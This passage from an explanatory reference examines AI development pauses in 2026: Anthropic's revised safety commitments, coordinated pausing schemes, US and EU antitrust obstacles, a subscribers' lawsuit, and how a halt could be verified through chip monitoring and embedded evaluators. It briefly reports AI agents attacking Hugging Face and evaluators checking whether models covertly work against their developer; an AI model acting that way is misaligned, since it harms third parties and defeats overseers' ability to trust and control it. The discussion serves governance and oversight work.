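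The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to find danger, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds might have forced it to stop work. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he says he felt the pressure. This is a serious problem for any capability trigger that the developer tests. It remains in version 3.0, because the lead and matching clauses also depend on Anthropic's own judgement that a model is highly capable or soon will be. Giving an outside evaluator the power to make that judgement would reduce the pressure without removing the commitment to pause.

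Without the threat of a pause, Anthropic also has less reason to finish its safeguards on time. It now publishes safety goals in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* but says they are not hard commitments. Karnofsky admits that embarrassment over missing them is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training, but he thinks realistic goals may motivate staff better than impossible ones. Chris Painter of METR worries that without fixed limits the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

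Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. They compare three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the last, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they think the change makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since publishing a worrying report will provoke less of a reaction than breaking a promise. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals.

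Their comparison leaves out a limited pause. Anthropic could have promised that whenever a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, it would stop for 60 days and only then consider what its rivals were doing. That sacrifice would have made its warning believable and given other companies time to respond, without the years-long halt that Karnofsky feared, though it would not have secured the model against a hostile state. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining from November to January suggests that it can withstand a pause of about this length.

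### What a revisable promise is worth to a rival

Suppose OpenAI is deciding whether to halt because Anthropic has promised to halt too. In the stag hunt described earlier, where each developer loses 600 in a catastrophe, a developer should stop if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will stop. OpenAI might think it 90% likely that Anthropic will agree that its condition has been met, 70% likely that Anthropic won't have changed the policy by then, and 80% likely that it will keep its word if the policy still stands. The combined chance that Anthropic stops is then just over 50%, so OpenAI has barely enough reason to halt even though each step is likely. If OpenAI also fears that a rival that kept developing would dominate it, it needs to be 80% sure, and Anthropic's promise isn't enough.

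Anthropic's record makes the middle figure hard to estimate. Karnofsky pushed for version 3.0 for about a year before the company adopted it, so Anthropic did not abandon the old promise impulsively. But it then amended the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Most of these amendments did not change its promises about competitors, but two changed the threshold for automated research, which determines when a model counts as highly capable.

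Anthropic can change when its promises apply without amending Appendix A. Version 3.4, for example, clarifies that AI progress at a constant overall speed does not count as acceleration under the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasonably explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But a rival that had relied on a broader reading would find that the duty to delay now began later or not at all.

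The amendment procedure gives a rival little protection. Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. A public change is much less harmful than a secret breach, because the rival learns of it at once and can resume work. But if Anthropic has prepared in advance and the rival needs a month to move staff and computing power back from other projects, the rival loses about a month.

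A revisable promise can be useful if a rival would lose little by trusting it. It might support a short halt between companies that can restart quickly, but it is unlikely to support one that leaves a company dependent on its competitor for a year. Anthropic could make its promise more useful by giving 60 or 90 days' notice of any change that weakened it and by fixing the definitions for the length of a halt. It could also require the Trust's consent to any weakening change. The Trust must already approve some Risk Reports, so this would extend an existing power.

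Mowshowitz's simpler remedy is to stop calling these statements commitments and say that Anthropic "intends" to follow them. This would be more honest but would give a rival less to rely on. Karnofsky describes the promises about competitors as a way to signal intentions and doesn't expect them to solve a coordination problem.

He also doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close to the frontier would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. The answer depends on whether these companies would prefer a joint halt to a joint race. If they would, a firmer promise from Anthropic could help, provided that something also kept them from cheating, but better wording won't persuade them to stop if they prefer the joint race.

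## Agreements among companies and antitrust law

A developer can weaken its own safety policy whenever its board agrees, so rivals can't rely on that policy for long. A signed agreement could bind several developers more firmly. But a main purpose of competition law is to keep rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to stop building new AI models looks very much like that.

### From a failed test to a joint pause

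The most developed plan for a joint pause is still the one in *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023). It has five steps. In the first, a developer tests a model for a capability such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer could write and run the tests itself or leave either task to outside evaluators.

If the model fails, A takes the second step and pauses on its own. It stops training the model and similar ones, and doesn't release any of them. It also restricts access to similar models that customers already use and publishes no related research, so that nobody else can quickly build the same capability. A company can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published, so Alaga and Schuett say members should not publish the weights of frontier models.

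In the third step, the other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models. A could tell them directly or announce it, or an outside auditor could tell them. In the fourth step, A isolates the model, protects it better against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer, for example with further training. In the fifth step, developers resume the paused work only if they have reached certain safety thresholds.

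Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail a test, or how similar another model must be for its developer to pause too. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and every harmless model has a 5% chance of failing by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 64%, and each false alarm could stop all five developers. With a 1% error rate, the chance is 18%. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high danger threshold, but a higher threshold also makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. If "similar" means nearly the same design, rivals can continue with a slightly different one. If it means any model trained with comparable computing power, one failed test stops all frontier development.

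A company that would have to stop alone has a reason not to look too hard for danger, as Karnofsky found at Anthropic. Under the joint pause, it loses less of its lead by reporting a failed test, because its rivals must stop too. But this halts rivals over a failure that wasn't theirs, and a company that is behind might welcome a result that stops the leader. Both problems are reasons to let outsiders run the tests.

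### Who decides and what binds

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) assesses how much risk each would pose to its members under US antitrust (competition) law.

| Version | Who decides that a developer must pause | What binds the developer | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer itself | Nothing except public pressure | Low |
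| Pausing agreement | The developers together, when they agree on the conditions | Its agreement with its rivals | High |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that tests every member's models | Its contract with the auditor | Lower than for an agreement, but still real |
| Legal requirement | Lawmakers, and a regulator that applies the rules | The law | Largely none |

Something close to the voluntary version happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, which is the reasoning behind the third step. But each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and nobody would have had grounds to complain if it had done nothing.

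In the shared-auditor version, each developer signs a separate contract that lets the auditor test its models and tell the other members if one fails, so developers need not sign anything with one another. Alaga and Schuett think involving a third party could avoid some antitrust problems. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. American courts already recognise *hub-and-spoke* conspiracies, in which rivals coordinate through a middleman. The separate contracts would therefore offer little protection if each developer signed only because it knew the others had.

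### The joint moves of 2026

The industry's leaders made several joint or nearly simultaneous calls for restraint in 2026, but none of these calls legally required any company to slow down.

The earliest was the July statement "Pacing the Frontier". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, but the statement gave their employers no new obligations.

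Amodei's September essay went further, setting out three steps. The first was to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. The second was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third concerned coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei called some forms of coordination among companies "legally challenging". He wrote that the government did not have to join the talks but would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2026) version of Huamani's report.

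Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also wrote that pacing is not stopping, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*. Their agreement did not settle how much anyone would slow down, for how long, or who would check.

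On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta signed even though it had not joined the September endorsements. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that month that it is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its terms concern how each company supervises itself, and a company could meet all of them while developing AI as fast as before.

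#### The proposals of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei asks for legislation instead of an agreement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to host embedded evaluators and assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

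Two further principles directly address the speed of development. A developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The developer could use the model for safety work immediately. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no figures for the thresholds.

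If a developer produced such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research for about half the time, though the developer could still use the previous model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers the waiting periods too short and says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

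Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. The difference suggests that Amodei would accept a wait four to six times as long if his rivals had to accept it too. In that sense, the proposed law would work like a conditional commitment, with Congress assuring each company that its rivals must also wait.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models.

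OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is easier to measure than intelligence, but developers' results are comparable only if they test on the same text and count words in the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at tasks without improving its perplexity, so the thresholds would need other tests too, as OpenAI accepts.

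OpenAI says it will publish its perplexity over time. It complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, it argues that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from being at a disadvantage. Publication might encourage rivals to be equally open, but it could also show them how close they are to the leader. In some versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge made the race more dangerous.

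### Why US law may forbid a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm to it. But a few kinds of agreement are *illegal per se*, which means that once the plaintiff proves the agreement existed, the court doesn't consider any justification for it.

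An agreement to limit output is a standard example of a per se violation, because it makes a product scarcer, just as price fixing does. If five developers agree not to train or release new models for six months, they limit the output of new models. Felstead therefore thinks a formal pausing agreement risks being illegal per se.

He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily treat agreed limits on output this way. The case concerned a limit on the number of college football games on television, but the Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist without some agreements between its teams. Developers could similarly argue that nobody can build safe frontier AI unless all developers accept some joint limits. But the Court struck down the television plan even under the rule of reason.

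#### The engineers' safety defence

A pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its case.

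This is close to the argument for an AI halt, in which developers say that competition makes them build dangerous systems. They could try to distinguish their case. Low fees might have tempted some engineers to do careless work, whereas the speed of AI development is itself part of the danger. And, as Felstead points out, a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the developers. A court might find these differences persuasive if the pause applied only to a model that had failed an independent test. But a judge could reply that if AI is this dangerous, Congress should regulate it, as legislatures have regulated the safety of bridges.

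#### Credible terms are also evidence

A developer can halt on its own without breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies only to agreements. But to make a joint halt credible, developers need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another of dangerous results, a way to verify that everyone has stopped, and penalties for those who have not. Felstead observes that these features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. An assurance contract for AI would leave the kind of written record that most cartels try to avoid, including signatures, a start date and inspection reports.

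Courts also generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law, so a developer that kept its promise might be unable to sue one that broke its own. A trustee might even be unable to hand over the cheater's deposit. The developers would then bear the legal risk of making the agreement without being able to enforce it.

It is unclear whether a public conditional promise counts as an agreement under antitrust law. If Anthropic promises to stop once OpenAI and Google stop, and they respond by stopping, a plaintiff could describe the promise as an offer and their response as acceptance. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to enforcement action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a company that printed newspaper advertising inserts. Valassis had told investors that it would raise its prices and not pursue its only rival's customers, but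 would resume a price war if the rival pursued Valassis's customers. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude.

An antitrust agency might well choose to ignore a promise to halt for safety, since it differs from a promise to raise prices. Still, a lawyer would probably prefer the developer to announce that it is stopping for its own reasons, as Amodei did in November. That is legally safer but does less to get rivals to halt too.

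#### How much the legal risk should matter

Defending an agreement in court could take years, even if the companies win. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and states can sue even if the federal government does not. Felstead thinks the prospect of such lawsuits discourages cooperation even where it might be legal.

Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that a one-year pause made their subscriptions worth 5% less. The loss would be $240 million, and the developers would owe triple that, or $720 million. The largest AI companies could afford this, and a developer that believed a pause would prevent a catastrophe ought to be willing to pay its share. The personal risk to executives may be a stronger deterrent, since price-fixing and similar conspiracies can be crimes punishable by up to ten years in prison. In practice, prosecutors mostly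 pursue secret cartels, and a publicly announced pause would be an unusual target. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a joint pause, but it doesn't fully explain why developers haven't agreed on one.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first case on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California and seek to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are from Florida and California. They claim that the companies publicly agreed to slow down together and that the agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions.

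Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to each company deciding on its own to slow down for safety, but regard an agreement among the companies as an illegal "shortcut". They say the alleged agreement began to take shape with the July statement, but trace it mainly to the statements of 12 September. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if its safety depends on "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

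The claim has obvious weaknesses. Amodei wrote that coordination would need the government's help, which suggests he didn't think he was making an agreement by publishing the essay. Public praise for an idea is also not a promise to carry it out, and the executives named no date, amount or penalty. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Alleging that rivals acted alike isn't enough, since they may have acted independently for the same reasons.

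Later events may help the subscribers' case somewhat. Altman had said that OpenAI could begin without an exemption, OpenAI paused training later in September, and Anthropic delayed pretraining in November. The subscribers could argue that this was the agreement in operation. The companies can answer that each had its own reasons for stopping. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult because all four companies kept improving their products during the autumn.

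So far the reported dispute has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). This ruling doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

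### How European law differs

Developers that sell in Europe also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In one respect it is even more explicit than the Sherman Act, because its list of prohibited agreements includes those that limit "technical development". But it also contains an exemption, which in principle is open even to agreements whose purpose is to restrict competition. An agreement must meet four conditions:

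- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that isn't indispensable.
- It doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The European Commission exempted an output restriction on these grounds in 1999. Manufacturers with more than 90% of European sales had agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines. The Commission found that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and that the environmental benefit to society was worth more than seven times the extra cost.

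In 2021 the European Commission reached the opposite result in a case about diesel cars. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required, although they had the technology. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel.

Like the washing-machine agreement, an AI halt would keep harmful products off the market for the benefit of everyone, including AI users. But like the carmakers, the developers would be withholding better technology from customers. They would find it hardest to prove that the restriction was indispensable, because the Commission could ask why each company couldn't make its own models safe. They would have to answer by explaining the race to the bottom, with evidence. They could at least present that argument in Europe, whereas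 a US court that considered the halt illegal per se would not hear it.

European courts do not triple damages, but the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Companies usually have to judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. A halt by American developers would still need to comply with US law, even if the Commission approved it.

### Does a slowdown protect the companies that are ahead?

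The worked game earlier in this reference shows why antitrust authorities are suspicious of agreements to halt development. Leaving catastrophes aside, each developer earned 60 if both stopped and 50 if both raced. So even if AI were completely safe, both companies would earn more by stopping together, and their customers would lose. Nobody could tell from the agreement alone whether the companies wanted to prevent a disaster or save money.

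A slowdown could also keep challengers out, as Bellamy and Frosst argue from the position of smaller developers. Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposal, calling it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

Amodei's proposed law would partly address this by exempting companies that aren't at the frontier. A challenger could then grow without the cost of audits and embedded evaluators until it had nearly caught up. Like the ceiling described earlier, capability thresholds that applied equally to everyone would also limit the leaders first. OpenAI also says it wants many companies to succeed, not one winner. But a company with large legal and safety teams would pass each threshold more easily than one facing the rules for the first time.

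The leading companies may also have too much influence over the rules. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says Anthropic has lobbied for only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would override some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a threat of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since promised to make strong legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock replies that Anthropic should back up that promise by supporting an actual bill that contains Amodei's proposals.

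Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", because regulators don't know how to tell which models will be dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers could write requirements for risk reports that would stop a determined company from complying only on paper. He says that Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with a California law and another that it really uses.

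These are good reasons not to let the companies write or judge the rules themselves, but they don't show that a slowdown would be bad for the public. If the danger is real, a halt may be worthwhile even though it also helps incumbents. Developers could make their motives more believable by giving up some of what they gain from the halt. They could put the money they save on training into safety research that outsiders can check, and let followers catch up to the same ceiling. They could also agree not to raise prices during the halt, but they would need legal advice first, since an agreement about prices is a classic antitrust violation even when it keeps prices low.

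### Guidance, an exemption or a statute

There are three main ways to reduce the legal risk.

| Solution | Who has to act | Protection from private lawsuits | Effect on a developer that wants to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | The Justice Department and the FTC | None directly, though courts may find it persuasive | None |
| Narrow exemption | Congress | Yes, for the conduct it covers | None |
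| Statute requiring developers to halt | Congress | Largely, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy | It has to stop too |

**Guidance** is the quickest option. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination they permit, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into the subject, and several submissions asked them to protect AI safety work. Felstead wants the agencies to specify in new guidelines when an arrangement to pause would fall under the rule of reason.

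Such guidelines would help companies share test results and discuss common standards, the "safety conversations" for which Amodei wanted a waiver. They would help much less with a binding halt. The agencies can promise not to sue, but they can't stop subscribers or state governments from suing, and a later administration could withdraw that promise.

**A narrow exemption** would protect companies reliably only if Congress enacted it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers a limited model. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture are judged under the rule of reason and owe only actual damages if they lose. But the law generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' separate research, as a halt would. A new exemption could cover pauses triggered by an independent evaluator if the terms were public, had an end date and did not extend to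 prices or customers. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies and thinks conditions of this kind are needed to prevent ordinary collusion.

An antitrust exemption would make an assurance contract between developers enforceable. That could be enough to bring about a halt if they are in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to halt as long as the others do. It wouldn't help if an essential developer refused to sign.

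**A statute** solves that problem within the United States because no developer can refuse. Companies that obeyed it would need no agreement with one another. Amodei similarly argues that self-regulation is not enough, since a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term.

The existing proposals differ greatly in how much they would stop. The October industry draft would leave the government with very limited powers to block a model, and Amodei's five principles would slow development and sometimes halt it. Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, begins with a halt. It would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place, and permanently ban AI that surpasses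 human intellectual abilities. But the president has called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX".

Companies that want such a law can campaign for it together. Under a line of Supreme Court decisions that began with *Noerr* in 1961, antitrust law generally doesn't apply to competitors who jointly ask the government to act, even if the law they want would limit competition. The July statement, which called on the government to support a global slowdown, therefore carries much less legal risk than a private agreement to slow down. The executives who endorsed Amodei's essay could also jointly ask Congress to order a halt, although they might break the law if they arranged one themselves.

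## Verifying a halt and responding to a breach

Even if Congress ordered a halt, or five developers signed an assurance contract, each developer would need to find out whether the others had stopped. This matters most for a conditional commitment, because a developer that can't tell whether its rivals have stopped doesn't know whether its own duty applies. A wrong guess could lead it to halt alone or to break its promise without knowing.

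A developer doesn't need perfect evidence that its rival is keeping to a halt. In the stag hunt described earlier, it had to be more than 50% sure that its rival would stop, or 80% sure if it also feared being dominated. Suppose it starts at 50%, and an inspector visits the rival and finds no forbidden work. The developer should now be 71% sure if the inspector misses 40% of violations, and 91% sure if the inspector misses only 10%. To reach 80%, the inspector has to catch at least three violations in four.

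A developer that wants to continue can use uncertainty about whether its rivals have halted as an excuse. Anthropic's June statement about pausing if rivals verifiably did, for example, set no standard of proof. Tech Trenches called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would never stop. Developers could limit such excuses by agreeing on a standard of proof before anyone halts.

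Governments face the same problem, which *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls the *assurance dilemma*. Two adversaries may both benefit from an agreement, but neither knows whether the other will keep it. The paper quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might carry on.

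### What outsiders can observe

| Activity | What outsiders could check | How a developer could evade the check |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip purchases, electricity use, data centres | Split the run between sites, or disguise it as work for customers |
| Reinforcement learning and small experiments | Records of what each group of chips computed | Use a small undeclared cluster |
| Algorithmic research | Internal documents, interviews with staff | Keep it off recorded systems, or call it safety research |
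| Internal use | Logs of which jobs used a model | Mislabel the jobs |
| Release | The product itself | Give a few customers private access |

Large training runs are hard to conceal completely. A modern AI chip, including its server and cooling, draws roughly a kilowatt or more, so 100,000 chips need at least 100 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellite images can show the buildings and power lines, but not what the chips are computing, and the data centres would still be running under a halt that lets companies keep serving customers. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nuclear inspectors can measure how highly a state has enriched its uranium, whereas computations leave no physical trace.

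Smaller training runs are easier to hide. Suppose a frontier pretraining run takes 100,000 chips 90 days. A secret cluster of 5,000 chips would need about five years to do the same work. But if a reinforcement learning run requires only a hundredth as much computation, the secret cluster could finish it in 18 days. A developer that already has a strong pretrained model could therefore keep improving it with relatively few chips.

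**Algorithmic research** may leave even less for an inspector of data centres to find. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Inspectors who counted only chips and electricity would have missed the change.

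A halt that covers only pretraining has the same weakness. Lifland's simulation, described earlier, suggests that delaying a pretraining run gains very little time while research continues. Stopping pretraining may therefore be among the least useful parts of a halt, although it is the easiest for outsiders to check.

Customers can easily see that a company has released nothing new, but they can learn little from this about what its staff are doing. A model can be in internal use months before its release. Three Anthropic models that METR examined had finished training between July and October but were still unreleased when METR reported in November. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speedup in AI progress becomes clear only when such models are included. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*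 (2026) argues that problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of finished models could not have caught them.

### Technical proposals and how ready they are

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a verification scheme. Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model weights they were training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints matched a declared, permitted run, partly by repeating short stretches of the training. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret stockpile.

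Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a hidden run used 1% of a developer's chips, inspectors who examined 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. Sampling is much less likely to detect small runs, and it can't find chips that inspectors don't know about.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines six layers of verification. One is built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people. The methods include:

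- *network taps*, which copy data passing between chips, since training a large model on many chips produces different traffic from serving customers
- partial re-execution, in which inspectors repeat some of the declared work on equipment they trust and compare the results
- sensors that measure signals such as power use, to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did
- whistleblower programmes, which could reveal work that the equipment missed.

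Several imperfect verification layers can work well together. If three layers each miss 40% of violations independently, only 6.4% get past all three. But the layers may not be independent, because a developer that controls a building could tamper with several devices at once.

Baker and colleagues caution that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), where they say they think states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances, in some cases with existing hardware, though other agreements would require large investments. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many ideal technical solutions aren't feasible yet but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections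 of data centres, can often replace them. If a halt began in the next few months, inspectors and cooperative staff would probably have to do most of the verification, because developers couldn't replace their existing chips in time.

#### Chips that refuse forbidden work

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want hardware that both detects and prevents violations. They describe *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, which Ammann helped propose in April 2025. A secure processor would monitor the information going to and from an AI chip and block forbidden computations, such as training beyond an agreed limit. If someone tampered with the device, it would disable the chip. An agreed quorum of the parties could update the rules.

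Because the processor itself checks the rules, a company wouldn't have to send details of its work to a rival or regulator. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse consider the design technically feasible, but it was still a proposal when they wrote. They want an open design and shared control because whoever controlled the updates would have great power over other countries' computing. A processor could probably enforce a limit on computation much more easily than a ban on capabilities research, since safety researchers may run very similar experiments.

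A developer could also protect its secrets with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic way to prove that it had followed a rule without revealing anything else about its system. For AI, these proofs still require so much computation that they suit only narrow uses.

### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators embedded in a company can ask why an experiment took place, which power meters cannot show. Amodei calls such evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that they could follow models through training, speak directly to employees and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for their access or reporting, or settled how to fund them.

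#### Access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions but can't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio,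 a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

#### Access at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three organisations that study AI models' behaviour or inner workings: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
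|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
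| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but says they fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and chooses which employees the team may speak to.

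According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. But Mowshowitz quotes a rule that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer reported that a forbidden run had restarted and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal but would need other evidence to publish the accusation. The rule may be reasonable in a study of model behaviour, but evaluators monitoring a halt would need to be able to warn the other members.

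#### Whether rivals would believe them

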